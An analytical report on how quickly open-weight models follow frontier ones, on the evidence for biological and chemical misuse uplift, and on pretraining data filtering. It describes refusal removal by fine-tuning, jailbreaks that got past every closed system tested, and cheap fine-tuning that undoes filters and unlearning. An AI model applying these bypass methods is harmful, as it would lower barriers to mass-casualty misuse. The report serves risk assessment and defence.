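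In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs also need it for experiments and for generating training data. Other labs may need bigger training runs than Anthropic does. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers but can't see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

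Running a model of fixed ability gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper chips and stronger competition. Over the same period, the price of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, so the best available results stay expensive even though last year's quickly become cheap.

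### Further training on an existing base

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, produces a base model. A developer can train one base further several times and release each result as a new model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 appears to use the same base as GLM-5.2, given its version number and its release only about two months later.

Training after pretraining can make a model much more capable. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the scores Kaplan published on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were also nearly level after pretraining but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are almost three times the gap between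 open and closed models on Epoch's own index in early 2026, although the two indices may not match exactly.

Anyone can train a model further once its weights are published. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 has to fund only the later training, because Z.ai has already paid for the base model.

### Unequal access to chips

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

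The formula from Ho and colleagues roughly converts this sevenfold disadvantage into months of frontier progress. With k at 0.168, 7.2 times as much computing adds 0.168 × ln 7.2, or about 0.33, to a model's score. Frontier scores rose by 0.55 a year, so 0.33 is about seven months. The separate k values from the three Llama families give five to nine months.

That is close to the lag testers measure. A shortage of chips could therefore explain the entire lag, if Chinese developers' algorithms and data are as good as American ones and if each country's share of chips reflects the size of its companies' training runs. Both assumptions are uncertain. If Chinese methods are worse, something else must be offsetting that disadvantage, and distillation is an obvious candidate.

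The logarithm in the formula also helps explain why such a large advantage in chips gives a lead of only months. Lambert suggests the same explanation for why open models have stayed so close to those of labs with vastly more resources.

### Secrecy and automated research

Frontier labs can widen the real gap by not releasing their best models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Claude models. 机器之心 reports that the one from September 2026 scored 181.8, already above the 179.4 of Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The latest scored 186.3, according to the same report. Keeping a model private also delays competitors from catching up through distillation, because they can't query it.

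The labs protect their methods as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier lab gets ahead with a new method, then other labs work out what it did and copy it. Copying may get harder as models move from programming into law, accounting and healthcare. GitHub has plenty of public code to train on, but Lambert writes that the data for newer tasks is more private and expects open models to struggle there.

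AI could also widen the gap by speeding up the leaders' own research. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures on how well its base models predict text. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But general capability scores haven't sped up as much, and the trend alone can't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. METR's work at Anthropic didn't settle the question either, because both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

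Developers behind the frontier can use AI for research too, including models the leading labs sell. Automating research gives the leading labs an extra advantage mainly if their unreleased models are much better at research than the ones anyone can use.

A leader can also choose to give up some of its lead. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. If its competitors don't slow down too, a six-week delay would remove a sizeable part of a lead of four to eight months.

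### Why companies publish weights

Open-weight models keep up with closed ones only if somebody continues to publish them. Lambert points out that the leading open-weight models were once almost always Meta's Llamas and now all come from China. If a few Chinese companies kept their next models private, the gap would start to grow, even if those models were excellent.

Publishing weights gives away an expensive product, so a company needs to gain something else from it. One gain is reputation. Lambert argues that Chinese developers want to look as though they are right behind the best closed models. Another gain is free research. When Llama was the leading open model, researchers in the US and China did their experiments on it, and now they use Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese labs also build on one another's published work. Businesses want cheap models they can run privately, and governments want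 AI they control.

Publishing model weights can also hurt competitors. If open-weight models are good enough at a fraction of the price, closed labs can't charge much for theirs, which Cloutier and colleagues say would be disastrous for the closed labs' margins. A company that earns little from selling access has less to lose by publishing.

These motives may not last. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models for paying customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, but the companies that trained those models may get none of the money. A developer that overtook the closed labs would also have a strong reason to start charging for access.

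### What falling costs mean for safety

Some of these causes are easier to reverse than others. Closed labs can ban accounts that they suspect of distillation or, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. A company can stop publishing weights. But nobody can take back a training method once it is public, or a base model that people have already downloaded.

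If the computing needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the computing used to train today's best model could match it in about 15 months, and one with a hundredth in a little over two and a half years. Both would need access to the best methods of the time, so secrecy could lengthen the wait, though distillation or starting from a downloaded base model could shorten it.

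The day after Kaplan's post, a user of the forum LessWrong wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figures seemed like really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a frontier model, clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train one. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have taken more operations. But even if they took ten times as many, the sixfold rate would make up the difference in about 15 months.

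As the cost of a dangerous ability falls, more developers can afford it, and some of them will not filter their training data, train their models to refuse, or test them before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can't prevent that by being careful with their own models. This may already have happened in cybersecurity, since Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 had no meaningful safeguards.

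## What open-weight models add to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risk

A hacking tool is software, so a model that can write and run code can do most of an attack by itself. A physical weapon is harder because somebody has to make it. That person needs the knowledge, practical skill, materials and equipment to make the weapon, and has to avoid notice until it is finished.

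A text model can supply knowledge directly and partly stand in for a teacher, for example by suggesting why an experiment failed. It can't provide a controlled substance or a laboratory. If it runs on the user's own machine, it can help with secrecy, because the privacy that ordinary users value in open weights also protects a would-be attacker.

An attacker must overcome every obstacle, so the chances of overcoming each one multiply. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 10% chance of managing the practical work and a 5% chance of obtaining the materials unnoticed. The overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the overall chance to four in 1,000. If the chance of obtaining the materials were one in a million, the model would still quadruple the overall chance, but only to less than one in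 ten million. A model's effect on the risk therefore depends heavily on the kind of weapon.

### Five kinds of weapon

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material. Producing enough of it takes an industrial programme that only states have managed, and governments guard the existing stocks. A better explanation of reactor physics from a model doesn't make the material easier to get, and states with such programmes employ their own physicists.

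Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Here too, the attacker has to obtain the material, which hospitals and companies need a licence to hold. A model might correct an attacker's misunderstandings, but the attack would still contaminate only one area.

A model has less new knowledge to add about explosives, because terrorists have used them for well over a century and instructions have long circulated in print and online. But far more people attempt bombings than any other attack in this group, so a small improvement in their competence could affect many attacks, though each would kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

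Published tests of AI models mostly cover biology. These judgements about nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons come from reasoning about materials and history, not from measured uplift.

The evidence on chemical weapons is somewhat better. Making them takes skill and endangers the maker, governments control many of the ingredients, and the harm grows only with the quantity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models with experts who had PhDs or similar experience, using more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology. The experts averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024 and were later ahead in chemistry too. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, and could not rule out that most had reached its early-warning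 level for biological and chemical risks. A firmer claim, according to the report, would need a detailed study of how an attack might happen.

Biology gets the most attention because a pathogen copies itself, so a small quantity could in principle do enormous harm, and because much of the equipment is standard in university laboratories. Knowledge and skill therefore make up a larger share of the barriers than they do for the other weapons. Specialised models of proteins and genomes, which developers also publish, are a concern alongside text models. Companies that make DNA to order control one of the remaining barriers.

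### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the released version refuses dangerous requests, which doesn't show what the model can do after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI estimated the upper limit of what an attacker could get gpt-oss-120b to do, before the company released it. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

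The retrained model refused almost nothing. OpenAI ran four biology tests comparing it with a version of the closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. The retrained model scored one point higher on one test and lower on the other three. It scored above the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but below it at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four more tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The version retrained for hacking improved little and also scored below o3.

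OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that level, even when trained with the company's own methods. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

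This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, but the comparison with other open models is uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models. Their upper limits are probably higher than their scores, which would make gpt-oss's marginal risk even smaller than it looked. The absolute result is less certain because the team had little specialist training data and conceded that further pretraining might add abilities they had missed. The four OpenAI tests also cover only biology, although the company's category is "biological and chemical".

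The comparison also soon became outdated. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by three to ten months, as they do in general ability, one would have reached ChatGPT Agent's level between October 2025 and May 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

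### A trial with 153 novices

A test score doesn't measure whether a chatbot helps a person get further in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone received goals for five tasks but no instructions. Together the tasks imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

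The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

Other results favoured the AI group. With AI, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

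The trial had too few participants for tasks this hard. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The main result is therefore consistent with the AI giving no help or a worrying amount.

Hong and colleagues also gave all participants a working laboratory and a stocked inventory, and they tested separate tasks rather than a whole project. Real attackers would have to find their own materials and premises, with or without a model.

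All the models in the trial were closed, but they ran without safety classifiers, so they are a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models of similar ability. The best open-weight models have probably since overtaken the models in the trial. CAISI judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after the trial ended.

### Why the results point in different directions

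The models look far more dangerous in knowledge tests than in the trial. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the closed model GPT-5.5 on 322 practical virology questions. It scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models it had tested by October 2025 scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about fixing failed experiments.

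Written exercises can also show large effects. In another study by the institute, non-experts planned a virology procedure using either a frontier model or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with the model. For example, if 10% of people succeeded with the internet alone, about 34% would succeed with the model. The institute checked selected plans in a laboratory, but a feasible plan still needs somebody who can carry it out.

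Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

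Skill at using models may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. Where heavy users do better, it could be because motivated people both ask more questions and work harder.

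Experts who question a model at length can notice things that a fixed test misses, but their verdicts depend on judgement. Three SecureBio researchers with PhDs spent about 22 hours questioning two versions of GPT-5.5. The model tended to give high-level direction but withhold practical detail, which they thought probably limited how much it could help novices, though experienced people might still benefit. Help for experienced people could be the more serious danger, because a trained biologist can check whether an answer makes sense and already has the manual skill that most participants in the trial were held back by lacking.

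Companies rely heavily on question-and-answer tests because they are cheap to run and easy to compare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that such tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The tests are good for showing that one model knows more than another, but estimating how much a ten-point rise in score changes the risk of an attack requires assumptions that the test results can't provide.

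Automation could eventually make manual skill matter less. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that remotely operated laboratories can automate particular workflows but not the full range of tasks a human researcher handles. Physical work is still a significant constraint.

### What newer open models know and refuse

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests on it.

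"A few months" is one of the few public estimates of the lag in biology, but its reliability is hard to judge without the underlying scores.

CAISI found the same model somewhat more cautious. On the private biology questions, GLM-5.2 was more forthcoming than the American models but answered less often than the other Chinese ones. Publicly available jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The two results are compatible, because a model may refuse an openly alarming question and still help with a technical task that has a peaceful use. CAISI still treats its figures as a lower bound on misuse, because it did not remove the model's refusals.

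In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Their open-source toolkit, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, removes the safeguards and measures the gap. They tested it on Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap was wider in larger models.

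Refusals conceal more dangerous knowledge in a larger model than in a smaller one. Suppose a small model could answer 30% of a set of dangerous questions and a large one 75%, but both refuse all of them. A test of refusals at release would rate them equally safe, yet once someone removed the refusals, the large model would answer 2.5 times as many of the questions as the small one. Tests of refusals alone will therefore become more misleading as open-weight models improve.

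Closed models aren't perfectly safe either. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. However, an expert needed ten minutes to extract answers about biological misuse from one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute saw much less progress in safeguarding open-weight models. As closed models become harder to misuse, the marginal risk of an equally capable open model grows.

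Much of this evidence is already old.

| Source | Models tested | Access | Newest model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families | Open | 2024 |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 18 models | 13 open, 5 closed | Mid-2025 |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, compared with o3 and open rivals | Both | August 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models | Closed | August 2025 |
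| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 |
| The Next Web, on SaferAI's test | GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 |

The only laboratory trial in the table used models that are now at least 15 months old, and the tests of newer models involve no laboratory work. Repeating the trial with a 2026 open-weight model with its refusals removed would be more informative than another question-based test.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

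In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes. It would come mostly from a small chance of a catastrophe, with no deaths in most years.

Greenblatt's calculation assumes that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%", meaning percentage points. But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of the headline figure.

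Reaching 100,000 expected deaths with pandemics the size of COVID-19 requires their probability to rise by 0.33 percentage points, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more". With a smaller rise, the average pandemic would have to be worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total. For example, an extra 0.02-percentage-point chance of a pandemic that kills 300 million people would add 60,000 expected deaths and bring the total to 90,000. Greenblatt also allows for the possibility that a well-publicised first attack would inspire others.

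The number of attackers matters just as much. The added yearly chance of a pandemic can be written as

Δp = N × u × s

where N is the number of serious attempts a year, u is how much open-weight models raise each attempt's chance of producing and releasing a pathogen that can spread, and s is the chance that such a release becomes a pandemic. One serious attempt a year, an increase of one percentage point and a one-in-three chance of spreading give 0.33 percentage points. With one attempt every ten years, u would have to be ten points to get the same result.

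Nobody has measured any of these three numbers well. Hong and colleagues' trial could not have detected a one-point increase, because each participant accounted for 1.3 percentage points. Its disappointing result for novices in a laboratory is therefore compatible with both Greenblatt's estimate and one a tenth as large.

Greenblatt compares the releases with a world in which closed models of the same ability have high-quality safeguards. If attackers can jailbreak closed models, some of the deaths would happen anyway, so open weights would add fewer. The estimate also assumes today's biological defences stay in place. Better defences would lower it, while models well beyond the threshold would raise it.

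Greenblatt calls the figure quite uncertain and doesn't conclude that people worried about AI takeover should campaign against such releases. Published weights help safety researchers outside the companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt guesses that these effects reduce the chance of a takeover enough to outweigh the deaths, but does not advocate for the releases. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely would weigh the same estimate very differently.

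### The record of bioterrorism

Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and most of the classic agents don't spread from person to person well enough for an attack to grow. Alexander expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then react.

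The record is good evidence that competent attempts are rare, which keeps N low, but it is a poor guide to expected deaths because a median ignores the size of the worst event. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed 30 million people, the median would be zero and the average would be 300,000. Even if the yearly risk of such a pandemic were 0.33%, there would be about an 85% chance of seeing none in 50 years.

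How much a capable model would help attackers also depends on why past attackers failed. If they lacked knowledge or skill, a model would help with the obstacle that has kept the numbers low. It would help less if they failed because they couldn't get materials or work unnoticed.

Alexander raises the best objection to relying on an early warning, that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody attempts one between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. As a rough calculation, if attempts come at random about once every five years and the stages are two years apart, the chance of no attempt in that time is about 67%. At one attempt a year, it is about 14%. Alexander still thinks a warning is likely, because AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and expects hacking to alarm governments in any case.

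That reply depends on a small attack happening before a large one. More attackers would make an early, small attack more likely, but they would also make a large one more likely if models improve quickly. The reply also depends on investigators discovering that a model had helped, and running a downloaded model leaves no record with the company that made it.

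## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Because refusals only hide dangerous knowledge, a developer may prefer to remove the subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Pretraining data filtering, as this is called, has withstood more tampering than any other safeguard built into a model's weights. But undoing it also costs less than $100 in computing in the cases where researchers have worked out the cost.

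### From keyword list to trained model

The most thorough public test of filtering comes from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, neither of which trains frontier models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that knew nothing about biological threats but were otherwise normal. As a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by specialists about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and a companion collection of 24,453 documents on the same subjects.

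The filtering began with a keyword list. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents, and a simple program searched all the training data for them. Any document with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training set without further checks. This step cleared 91.58% of the documents in the main training data with very little computation, since searching for words doesn't require AI.

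The other 8.42% included plenty of harmless text, because documents such as hospital newsletters can also mention pathogens. In the full version of the filter, a classifier estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain threat-related material. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold and returns the rest to the training data. The classifier is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI), and the classifier needed only 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

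The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion contained more instructions and specialist text. For the models trained on filtered data, they repeated a little of that data to make up for what the filter had removed.

The two main filtered models relied on the classifier less than this description suggests. The strong filter skipped it and removed everything the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, then used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there. This heavy reliance on a keyword search is encouraging for developers with little money, but it wastes a lot of good text. The classifier is wasteful too, since *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov,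 Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when it catches 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant.

### How well the ignorance lasted

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. To measure knowledge more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on it.

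The researchers found no loss in the filtered model's general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But they excluded virology and medical genomics from these tests because both overlap heavily with the material they meant to remove, and their biology test covered only high-school and college courses. So the model kept its knowledge of ordinary biology, but the tests don't measure how much less useful it became to someone developing a vaccine.

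The team next fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio documents to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than the best defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of the defences added after training. Many companies fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons, so many copies would accidentally lose a safeguard that breaks under such training.

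O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the WMDP-Bio documents to include errors, then mixed the altered documents into the last phase of training. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

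Filtering can keep a paper out of a model's training data, but the model can still use the paper if a user pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract, so combining it with filtering covered a weakness of each. But every defence the team tested failed when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

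They argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the right paper can read it without help. That seems too optimistic, because a novice may not understand the paper, and explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best. The person, or the model's search tool, still has to find the right paper, and Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than laypeople at searching for answers in their own field. Models that know a field may also search it better, but Casper and colleagues know of no tests of this on large models. Papers also tend to omit the practical troubleshooting that novices struggled with in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

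The same weakness also helps honest users. A virologist can give a filtered model the papers missing from its training data and get reasonable help, though probably less than from a model trained on the field's literature.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Dangerous knowledge sometimes appears in short passages within otherwise useful documents. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English pages and found that it had still learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter individual tokens. If a long, useful article contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter has to either keep the whole article or discard it.

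Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried two ways of filtering out medical tokens. The first let the model read the tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The second replaced the tokens with a blank marker and worked better.

Filtering out medical documents left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. Blanking out medical tokens instead reduced that fraction to one seven-thousandth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse in subjects outside biology and medicine.

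A 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a common form of unlearning (training a finished model to lose knowledge it already has). At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token blanking took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. This 1.5-fold advantage is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over their own baselines, so the benefit of document filtering seems to depend a lot on the set-up.

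Token filtering made models easier to control, despite the risk that a model that had never seen a subject would not recognise when to refuse questions about it. After the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the one with blanked tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

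In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to a document filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model, and Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts small.

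### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters miss some dangerous documents, and the model learns from these as it does from any other. Knowledge localisation is meant to limit the damage by controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns about a subject. Each training example normally produces a small adjustment to every weight, called a gradient. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these adjustments, depending on the example, so that material on a chosen subject changed only a chosen part of the network, which the developer can delete after training.

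Shilov and colleagues refined the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a tiny part of each layer for biology, then deleted it. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million after RMU. The figure was 85 million for a filter that removed only biology, and 92 million for a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method therefore resisted relearning as well as the strict filter did, without discarding the neighbouring sciences, but it needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

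Localisation is most useful when labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, confined the Spanish to a removable part, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% as many. Once the removable part has started to specialise, similar text mostly changes that part even without a label.

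In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to several subjects at once. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. With only half of the data labelled, removing a module worked better. The model without the relevant module predicted text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training, while a model trained on filtered data did as well as one that had completed 85%.

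A company could use this method to sell the complete model to vetted customers and publish the weights with the virology module deleted. The company would no longer have to choose between a capable product and a safer release, which removes one of the main commercial objections to filtering. Roland and colleagues warn that the method would complicate training at a large company, and they don't know whether the separation survives later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. They also tested recovery of the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used.

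### Undoing the filter on protein models

Specialised biological models process biological data instead of ordinary language. A protein language model, for example, treats a protein as a string of amino acids and learns to fill in missing ones. Scientists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. The models are small compared with those behind chatbots.

Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning Evo 2 made it better at predicting the effects of mutations,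 although its predictions still matched the measured effects only modestly. Nobody outside the project has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it's hard to say how much the filter had achieved before fine-tuning.

For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others without viral proteins. They then scored how well each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in those trained without viral data. For non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

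Filtering had more effect on larger models and did little harm elsewhere, but its effect varied across viral families. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, and the mutation scores for some other families hardly changed.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. In the most expensive case, this took the largest model between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. An exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during the process. An H100 can do at most 989 × 10^12 operations a second, and they assumed that training achieves 34% of that:

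989 × 10^12 × 0.34 ≈ 3.36 × 10^14 operations a second

14 × 10^18 ÷ (3.36 × 10^14) ≈ 41,700 seconds ≈ 11.6 hours

24 × 10^18 ÷ (3.36 × 10^14) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 19.8 hours

Undoing the filter costs between $46 and $79, at $4 an hour for one H100. Training the model took roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so undoing the filter took less than half a percent of the original compute.

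### The most durable safeguard, for under $100

Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far, but they estimate that someone could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Both claims can be true because the alternatives are very weak.

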